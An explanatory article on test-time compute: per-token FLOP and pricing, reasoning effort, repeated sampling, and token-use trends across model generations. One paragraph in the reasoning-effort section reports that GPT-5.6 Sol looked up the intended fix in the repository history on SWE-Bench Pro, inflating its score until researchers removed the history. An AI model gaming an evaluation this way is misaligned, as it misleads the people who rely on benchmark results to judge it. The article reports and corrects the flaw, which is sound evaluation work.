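# Test-time compute and the cost per task of reasoning models

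## What is test-time compute, and why could it limit the number of AI workers?

Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses to perform one task, as distinct from training compute, which a developer uses beforehand to produce the model. Running a trained model is called inference, so much of the literature uses the term "inference compute" instead. Until 2024, developers improved language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by training larger ones on more text. Since late 2024, they have also trained models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and a hard question can now take many times the computation of an easy one.

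Some forecasts of how much work AI systems could do estimate how many people's output a given stock of chips could match. If difficult work takes more computation per task than earlier work did, the same chips may match the output of fewer people.

### Tokens, forward passes and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In a forward pass, the model runs the text so far through its layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model can read a whole prompt in a single pass because all the prompt's tokens already exist. Writing is slower because each new token needs its own pass, which has to wait for the one before it (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). An answer of a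 thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes in a row.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training has fixed inside it. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a model with N parameters that writes T tokens, this gives a simple approximation:

computation ≈ 2 × N × T FLOP

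The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), and researchers use it to compare reasoning methods on an equal compute budget, as in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

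Suppose V4-Pro writes 20,000 tokens to solve a problem. Each token takes 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion FLOP, so the whole answer takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

The dollar cost of that compute depends on how fast chips run and what they rent for. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) for running models, and that they delivered about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. At this rate, the answer takes one H100 about eight seconds. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumed that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so eight seconds would cost a little under half a cent.

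Customers pay more than the half-cent estimate. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that DeepSeek would raise its V4-Pro price in August 2026 from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours, with a half-price rate at other times. This raises the peak price of the 20,000 tokens from 1.7 cents to 7.9 cents, with no change in the FLOP per token. The half-cent figure is rough because it relies on an estimate of how heavily OpenAI loads its chips and excludes idle hours, staff and profit.

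It also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the cost of one forward pass in a standard model at about

2N + 2 × n_layers × d_attn × n_ctx

where n_layers is the number of layers, d_attn the width of the attention output and n_ctx the length of the text so far. The second term grows with every token written. Added up over an answer of T tokens (with a short prompt), it comes to n_layers × d_attn × T², so that doubling the length of the answer doubles the first part of the bill and quadruples the second. For short texts the second part is small enough to ignore. For very long ones it can dominate, and *DeepSeek-V4* calls this quadratic growth a fundamental constraint on long reasoning. DeepSeek's remedy was to compress the record of earlier tokens.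 With a million tokens of text in place, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. The simple rule is thus a fair guide at moderate lengths and too low at extreme ones, by an amount that depends on the design of the model.

### Reasoning models

A language model does about the same amount of computation in each forward pass, whether the next token is a comma or part of the key step in a proof. So the most direct way for it to put more computation into a harder problem is to write more tokens before it answers. Researchers used this before 2024 by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the prompt. The resulting intermediate text is called a chain of thought.

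OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

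The announcement also included two charts of AIME accuracy. In one, accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other, it rose with the amount of computation the finished model used on the exam. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor, but OpenAI did not show the actual amounts. The gains did not extend to every type of work, since human raters did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

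A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and most leading models are now reasoning models. Customers can usually choose a reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers lists values from "none" to "max", though a given model may not offer all of them. OpenAI's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, with more on complex tasks. OpenAI hides these tokens from the customer but bills them at the output rate. A customer who sets the length limit too low can pay for a long chain of thought and get no visible answer, and OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

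### Training cost and inference cost

A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, because it also involves working backwards through the model to adjust it. Generating text takes about 2. A model of any size has therefore used as much computation in operation as in training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens in its main training phase, so it reaches that point after generating 99 trillion tokens, or about five billion answers of 20,000 tokens. This calculation leaves out the later reinforcement learning and any abandoned experiments.

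A large provider could handle volumes like that. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT received about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025, though most were presumably much shorter than 20,000 tokens. Erdil wrote the same year that total spending on inference had become comparable to the cost of the initial training and in some cases exceeded it.

The effect of an improvement on the cost per task depends on whether it comes from more training or from more computation per answer. If a developer doubles the training budget without making the model larger, the extra cost is spread over billions of answers and adds almost nothing to each. But if the improvement comes from making chains of thought twice as long, every hard answer costs about twice as much, however many customers there are. For this reason, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes inference as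 a variable cost, which a company cannot dilute by serving more users.

Spending at run time does have an advantage, because the user can save it for the tasks that need it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. Making the model itself ten times larger raises the cost of every task, including the easy ones.

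### Tokens, computation, price and time

Reports on the cost of reasoning variously measure tokens, computation, the price charged or wall-clock time, which is the time that passes between the start and the end of a task. The four often rise together, and it is tempting to read one as a stand-in for another. The price list for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, shows them coming apart. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives three rates for its output: $10 per million tokens for batch jobs, which the customer submits in bulk and collects later, $20 for standard service and $40 for a fast mode. For the same answer of 20,000 tokens this means:

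| Service | Tokens | Computation | Price of output | Time to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 20,000 | about the same | $0.20 | no immediate reply |
| Standard | 20,000 | about the same | $0.40 | standard speed |
| Fast | 20,000 | about the same | $0.80 | as little as 40% of standard |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the fast service as the same model with the same capabilities, configured to generate up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. It costs twice as much and takes up to 60% less time to generate the same number of tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists a similar service for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, also at twice the standard rate.

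Speed costs money for a physical reason as well as a commercial one. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every forward pass, and providers spread that work over a batch of requests from many customers at once. In the simplest case, one chip and short texts, Erdil gives the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- the time to read the parameters from memory, divided by the number of requests in the batch;
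- the time to do the arithmetic for one token, which is 2N FLOP divided by the speed of the chip.

When the batch is large enough, arithmetic limits the chip's speed, and the cost per token is as low as it can be. To go faster than one chip allows, the provider splits the model over several chips, each of which reads a smaller share of the parameters. The chips then have to exchange results in every layer and do no useful arithmetic while they wait. In a simplified version of Erdil's model that includes this delay, the fastest arrangement uses about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest one, though both use the same number of FLOP. A provider that sells speed can therefore produce fewer tokens a day with the same hardware, and this loss would not show up in a count of FLOP alone.

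One model can also write more tokens than another and still use less computation. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and needs about 26 billion FLOP per token, compared with 98 billion for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. If Flash wrote three times as many tokens as Pro on some problem, it would still use a fifth less computation, and the two answers would cost the same at DeepSeek's peak prices of August 2026. Token counts also depend on how a model divides text. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models divide text differently from their predecessors and may need up to 35% more tokens for the same words.

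### The argument that fewer AI workers fit on the same chips

Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which its developer can then use to run copies of the model. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that put the number of copies in the millions. A very large AI workforce could then appear almost as soon as the model is ready. Ord argues that reasoning models change this, because a model that owes its ability to a hundredfold increase in computation per task can do only 1% as many tasks as if the same ability had come from training.

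Put in terms of tokens, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harder work needs more tokens per task. Epoch AI accepts this much: harder tasks often require more steps, and reinforcement learning does not seem to pack more of those steps into a single forward pass.
2. A fleet, meaning the set of chips available for running models, produces a limited number of tokens a day. For the OpenAI fleet described above, Epoch AI assumed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token of GPT-5, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
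3. So the same fleet supports fewer AI workers.

An AI worker here means the amount of AI output that equals one human's working day, on tasks that the AI can do. If a fleet of model instances generates 10 trillion tokens a day and a day of human work takes one million tokens, the fleet supports 10 million AI workers. If a day of human work takes 100 million tokens, the same fleet supports 100,000. The number of AI workers differs from the number of concurrent agents, which are the instances running at a given moment. A fleet might run the same number of instances but have each take a hundred times as long per task. Ord points out that the total is the same whether one counts fewer copies or slower ones, since the human-equivalent work done per day falls equally.

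The argument can fail because the number of AI workers depends on the tokens needed to replace an hour of human work, rather than on tokens per task. Harder tasks usually take people longer too. If a task that takes a person ten times as long also takes the model ten times as many tokens, the tokens per hour of human work and the number of AI workers stay the same. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Epoch AI cites on this point, says that even the high initial costs have to be compared with the cost of a human doing the same task.

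The limit on the number of AI workers can also ease over time. Ord's hundredfold increase applies to a new model at release, so it describes the frontier cost, the cost of running whichever model scores best on a particular date. Epoch AI's reply to him is about the fixed-capability cost, the lowest cost on a particular date of reaching a given score. Developers can lower this cost by training small models to imitate large ones, shortening the chain of thought and moving to better chips. Each year's best model can cost more to run than the last while the previous year's level of ability gets cheaper. AI workers at a given level of ability would then be scarce when a model first reached that level, and the shortage would ease as the fixed-capability cost fell.

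## How does more computation at run time improve answers, and where does it stop helping?

A model can use extra tokens on a hard problem to write one long chain of thought, make many separate attempts, search through partial solutions, or take a longer series of actions with tools.

### Ways to spend more tokens

The simplest method is a longer chain of thought, in which later steps can build on results the model has already written down. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then it only has to add the two results.

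A model can also finish an answer, criticise it and write a new version. But it may spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the resulting change in accuracy as

(1 − p) × r − p × d

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, revision adds 7.5 percentage points. If it starts at 90%, revision costs it 2.5 points, because there are so many more right answers to spoil.

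Repeated sampling gives the model the same problem many times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Choosing among them requires a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or an outside checker, such as a set of software tests.

Tree search selects among partial answers. The model writes several possible first steps, and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, rates each one. The software keeps the best few, the model writes several continuations of each, and this repeats until there are complete solutions to compare. A bad start then wastes only a few tokens, provided the reward model gives it a low score.

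In an agent loop, the model writes a command, software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model generates its next step from the updated text. This adds outside information, such as a failed test that exposes a mistake the model would have missed when rereading its own work. But the model has to process the growing text on every turn. If each turn adds the same amount, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

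*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. On the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every reasoning effort, the average number of model calls nearly doubled between low effort and the highest effort tested, from 14.7 to 28.4. The input cost per task grew to about 3.5 times as much, from $0.17 to $0.60.

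### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 2% this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance that all fail | Coverage |
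|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 35 | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| 230 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A model that fails 49 times out of 50 will almost certainly produce a correct answer somewhere in 230 attempts. The cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but each attempt adds less than the one before to coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct. The first attempt adds two percentage points, the 36th adds about one, and the 231st adds 0.02.

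The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, so putting its average success rate into the formula greatly overestimates coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on problems from programming contests. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 0.02%. If every problem had had that rate, 10,000 attempts would have given 86% coverage. Actual coverage was 7.1%, because the successes came from a small share of the problems.

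This spread of difficulty also helps to explain why scores tend to rise with the logarithm of spending. Repeated sampling will probably solve a problem after about 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is ten attempts when p is 10%, a hundred when it is 1% and a thousand when it is 0.1%. If a benchmark has about as many problems in each of these ranges, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems. If ten times the spending adds 10 points, going from 50% to 80% costs a thousand times as much. Scores stop rising when the model has no realistic chance of solving any of the remaining problems. A single chain of thought could follow a similar curve if the length of reasoning that problems need varies as widely as their difficulty does.

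Brown and colleagues found this pattern in five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. They modelled coverage after k attempts as exp(a × k^b), fitting a and b to each model and task, though the fit was visibly poor for one model on formal proofs.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

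### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user also has to know which one it is. In the example with p = 2%, 230 attempts give on average four or five correct answers and about 225 wrong ones. If the same wrong answer turns up in 10% of the attempts, it will almost certainly beat the right answer in a majority vote, and taking more samples makes that more certain.

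An outside checker can pick out rare correct answers, but it has to reject almost all the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all 20 along with 5% of the wrong answers. It then accepts 49 wrong answers, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

Brown and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then selected an answer by majority vote, by a reward model and by a combination of the two. The largest improvement in accuracy that any of these methods made over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods had largely stopped improving by around 100 samples.

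Programming tasks come with tests, which do much better but are also imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results when rerun on the same code.

Newer models can still produce a correct answer without selecting it. Yang and colleagues gave five low-priced reasoning models 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work. In one programming condition, each model wrote three programs and then named the one it would submit. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55, mostly because the selection stage returned no usable choice.

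Yang and colleagues then applied a simpler rule to the same programs, choosing the one that passed the most example cases printed with the task. This would have raised GLM-5's total to 87 and the total for all five models from 376 to 453 correct submissions out of 500. It would also have lowered the cost by 12% to 49%, because no model had to do the judging. Mathematics problems have no such examples. On those problems, a model acting as judge found 186 correct answers and a majority vote found 182, a difference within the margin of error.

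### Difficulty and the choice of method

Shortly before OpenAI released o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues asked which method suits which problem in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024). They used 500 test questions from MATH and a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they trained to revise answers and score steps. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples, then chose the best method for each level.

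Easier problems gained more from revising one answer, since the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems gained more from fresh attempts or tree search, which can explore different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty let the model reach the same accuracy as best-of-N sampling, which draws N samples and keeps the one with the highest score, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which would be large at 2,048 samples per question.

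They also compared their model, given extra test-time compute, with one about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping the total computation for training and use the same. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions. It could also do better on harder ones if it had few questions to answer relative to the amount of text it was trained on. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little. In terms of the coverage formula, p was so close to zero that no practical k would help, and only a better-trained model could raise p.

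Later studies agree that the best method depends on the case. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on mathematics once the researchers had tuned the method to the model, the step scorer and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no method was always best, but that the score of the best method at each compute budget rose steadily as the budget grew. A user who keeps adding compute to one method may therefore see the score fall, but would still gain by switching to the method that suits the budget.

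### What a higher reasoning effort buys

Most customers set a reasoning effort rather than choosing between these methods, and the model uses the extra tokens as it was trained to. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several settings on four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks that an agent carries out on the command line.

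| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

On all four benchmarks, scores rise most between no reasoning and low effort. Open models also level off at the highest effort settings. On AIME, going from high to maximum effort raised scores by 4.4 points for GLM-5.2, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 0.6 for Inkling, but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 2. The exam has only 30 problems, so differences of this size may be noise.

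"Corrected" in the last row means that Sun and colleagues removed a flaw from SWE-Bench Pro. The original environment contained each software project's history, including the fix that the agent was supposed to write. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers deleted the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. The margins of error are wide because there were only 44 tasks, and some other models still gained from higher effort in the corrected version. But much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent gain from longer reasoning may have come from looking up the answer.

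A model can also fail at higher effort on tasks it solves at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. Such failures may be due to chance rather than the extra reasoning. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at either setting and runs once at each, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked their finding against another benchmark with four runs per task and concluded that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

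The evidence that more effort often fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Because the 21 include ties, the abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs is too strong. The models date from 2025, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far fewer than current models use on hard tasks.

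Recent results for single models are just as mixed:

- In *CaveBench* (2026), which has 200 questions about physical apparatus, high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%.
- In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data. At low effort it never scored above 11% of an expert's result. Its average was 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at maximum effort, with three sessions at each. Sessions at the default setting ranged from 8% to 89%, so the last three averages are indistinguishable. The maximum setting cost $69 per session and the default $34.
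- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents use tools, higher effort helped both of the models tested at several settings.

A long chain of thought can also be a sign that the problem is hard. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote four to six times as many reasoning tokens in a typical failed attempt as in a typical successful one. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning and more failures, so these figures don't show that the model would have done better by stopping earlier. They do suggest that failed attempts account for a large part of the cost.

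### Which tasks reward extra spending

Extra computation helps most on problems with many steps, where the model already has the knowledge it needs and some chance of success. Competition mathematics is the clearest example, and long programming tasks are another. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 such programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60% at low effort for $1.69 a task and 80% at extra-high effort for $6.04. These figures allow a second attempt at a task only if the first failed.

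For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 3% to 71%, and the cost per task from 3 cents to 43 cents. Luna's cost per solved task fell from about $1 to 60 cents, because at low effort nearly all the money went to failed tasks. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

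More computation doesn't improve results on tasks that a model already solves at low effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort settings, and on one of them the cost rose from $1.00 at low effort to $2.71 at high. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks every setting solved, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest; the models didn't stop early when a problem was simple.

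More computation helps less on questions that depend on knowledge. Reasoning can combine facts a model has learned, but it can't supply missing ones. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for their experiments because they expected test-time compute to help most where the model already has the basic knowledge. In the table above, going from no reasoning to extra-high effort removes 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on AIME and 61% on GPQA. This is only rough evidence, because GPQA also requires reasoning and some of the remaining errors may have causes other than missing knowledge.

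Forecasting has a similar limit, since the answer isn't yet available to anyone. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news of early 2026 to agents at their maximum effort and asked them to predict 330 events. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, used 12.4 million tokens in a single run and reached an accuracy of 25%. The open models scored worse than they would have by making no forecast, but their scores became positive when the researchers gave them better tools and instructions.

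In some agent tasks, delay hurts performance or a second try isn't possible. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in the video game League of Legends, which continues while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium effort, and 6 at high effort. Its response time was more than twice as long at high effort as at low. A difference of three tasks is small, but none of the three models completed more tasks at high effort than at low.

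Yang and colleagues found no average gain on agent tasks either, whether the models compared plans before acting or reviewed their work as they went. An agent that has already changed a file or sent a message can't simply discard the attempt and sample another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 office-type workflows with regular self-review, down from 78 without it. The planning tests are weaker evidence because two of the five models usually failed to produce a plan or a valid choice between plans, so those two models' results mostly measure how well they handled the required format.

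Even when extra computation improves accuracy, a better model may reach the same accuracy for less money. In the study by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with a single answer, at 5 cents a problem. With three answers and a judge, it solved 52 at 18 cents a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer, at 10 cents a problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, using three answers and a judge cost 9 cents a problem, slightly less than Opus but with lower accuracy.

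Because the benefit varies so much between tasks, users can save money by spending more only where they need to. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and goes to the highest only after an outside check finds a failure. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77% of tasks this way for $3.80 each, about a third less than two attempts at extra-high effort, which solved 80%. Models asked to choose the effort from the task description alone did no better overall than a random choice. Raising effort after a failure requires a reliable way to check the result, which many real tasks don't have.

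## Are newer models using more tokens per task, or fewer?

Newer models need fewer tokens to reach a score that an older model has already reached. But they also take on longer jobs, and one such job can use over a thousand times as many tokens as a conversation. The trend depends on what the comparison holds fixed:

- Tokens at the same score, on the same problems, have fallen quickly.
- Tokens at each model's best setting rose when reasoning models arrived, but for OpenAI's models they fell during 2026.
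- Tokens per session cover everything a model reads and writes during a whole job. They grow as customers give models longer work.

### Why reinforcement learning lengthens the chain of thought

DeepSeek described the growth of reasoning during training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an early open reasoning model. It trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward for being correct and for putting its reasoning in the required format, and its length made no difference. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

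advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model checked its work or tried a second approach in the four correct answers, it will do so more often. Checking and retrying take extra tokens, so the answers get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

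R1-Zero's average response length rose steadily during training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it re-examined its work. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of 10,400 training steps and to 65,536 after that. Length and accuracy both jumped when the limit rose. The old limit had probably held the model back, since an answer cut off before its final result can't be rewarded as correct.

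Other groups then trained similar models. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepScaleR raised its limit on answer length from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved each time. But answers don't always fill the limit. Light-R1's answers settled at around 9,000 tokens with a limit of 24,000, and DAPO's settled at around 5,000 with a limit of 16,000.

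Making answers longer doesn't by itself improve them. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of encouraging length directly. Answers grew longer, but performance fell in every variant except one that rewarded reasoning steps instead of length.

Reinforcement learning also increases token use by making harder tasks possible. Epoch AI points out that it lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute, largely because they can now make good use of longer outputs. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens per problem across all models and settings tested grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. So when researchers replace an old benchmark with a harder one, the average token count will rise even if no model uses more tokens on the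 same problems.

### What makes reasoning shorter

A developer can penalise length during training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One of them measures each answer against the correct answers to the same question:

f(length) = σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a separate constant sets the strength of the penalty. The value of σ is 0.5 for an answer of average length, 0.73 for one a standard deviation longer, and 0.27 for one a standard deviation shorter. Because the comparison is with answers to the same question, a hard question that needs a long answer doesn't increase the penalty. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they aren't evidence of what the large developers do, but Epoch AI reports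 that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

How many tokens a developer can cut depends on how many of them improve the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its thinking mode on and off. Accuracy was 77.1% with an average of 8,728 tokens when thinking was on, and 53.0% with 1,943 tokens when it was off. If many of the extra 6,785 tokens were redundant exploration, a shorter chain of thought could keep the 24-percentage-point gain.

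Another way to save tokens is adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons to each request. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documented defaults for Claude Sonnet 5 are adaptive thinking and high effort. Defaults differ between models, even from the same developer, so a test of two generations at their default settings may compare different levels of effort.

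The effort setting matters because thinking makes up most of the output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculated that, across a range of reasoning runs, a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens went to thinking. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at extra-high. If the visible answers stayed the same length, the model wrote about 80% more thinking tokens at extra-high. Accuracy improved only slightly.

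A model can also use fewer tokens if it does more within each forward pass. For example, a model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one step doesn't need to write out the two partial products. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests this ability by preventing models from writing any reasoning before they answer. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, and rates each question by how long a person needs to solve it.

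Epoch AI says that reasoning ability within a single forward pass appears to be growing exponentially, though this may require larger models. If it does, each token takes more computation, and the fall in tokens per task could save much less than it appears to.

### Token counts by generation

Epoch AI's clearest example of falling token use at the same score comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at low effort to do the same. Token use fell 88% in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token. Comparing the new model's low setting with the old model's high one is fair because the question is how few tokens are needed to reach a given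 score. However, two models on one benchmark are not enough to establish how fast token use is falling.

Anthropic made a similar claim about programming. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a news article on the release of Claude Opus 4.5, reports that at medium effort the model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while using 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and used 48% fewer output tokens.

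Many of the token counts for 2026 models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests on models from all the main developers. Its Intelligence Index combines many evaluations, and its Coding Agent Index covers programming agents. The table lists its counts alongside those from Epoch AI and Anthropic.

| Newer model | Compared with | Tokens | Score | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
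| GPT-5.2, low | o4-mini, high | 88% fewer | about the same on FrontierMath | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% fewer | the same on SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% fewer | 4.3 points higher | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | GPT-5.4, extra high | about 40% fewer | higher on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
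| GPT-6 Astra, max | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | about 67% fewer | 7 points higher on the Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis |

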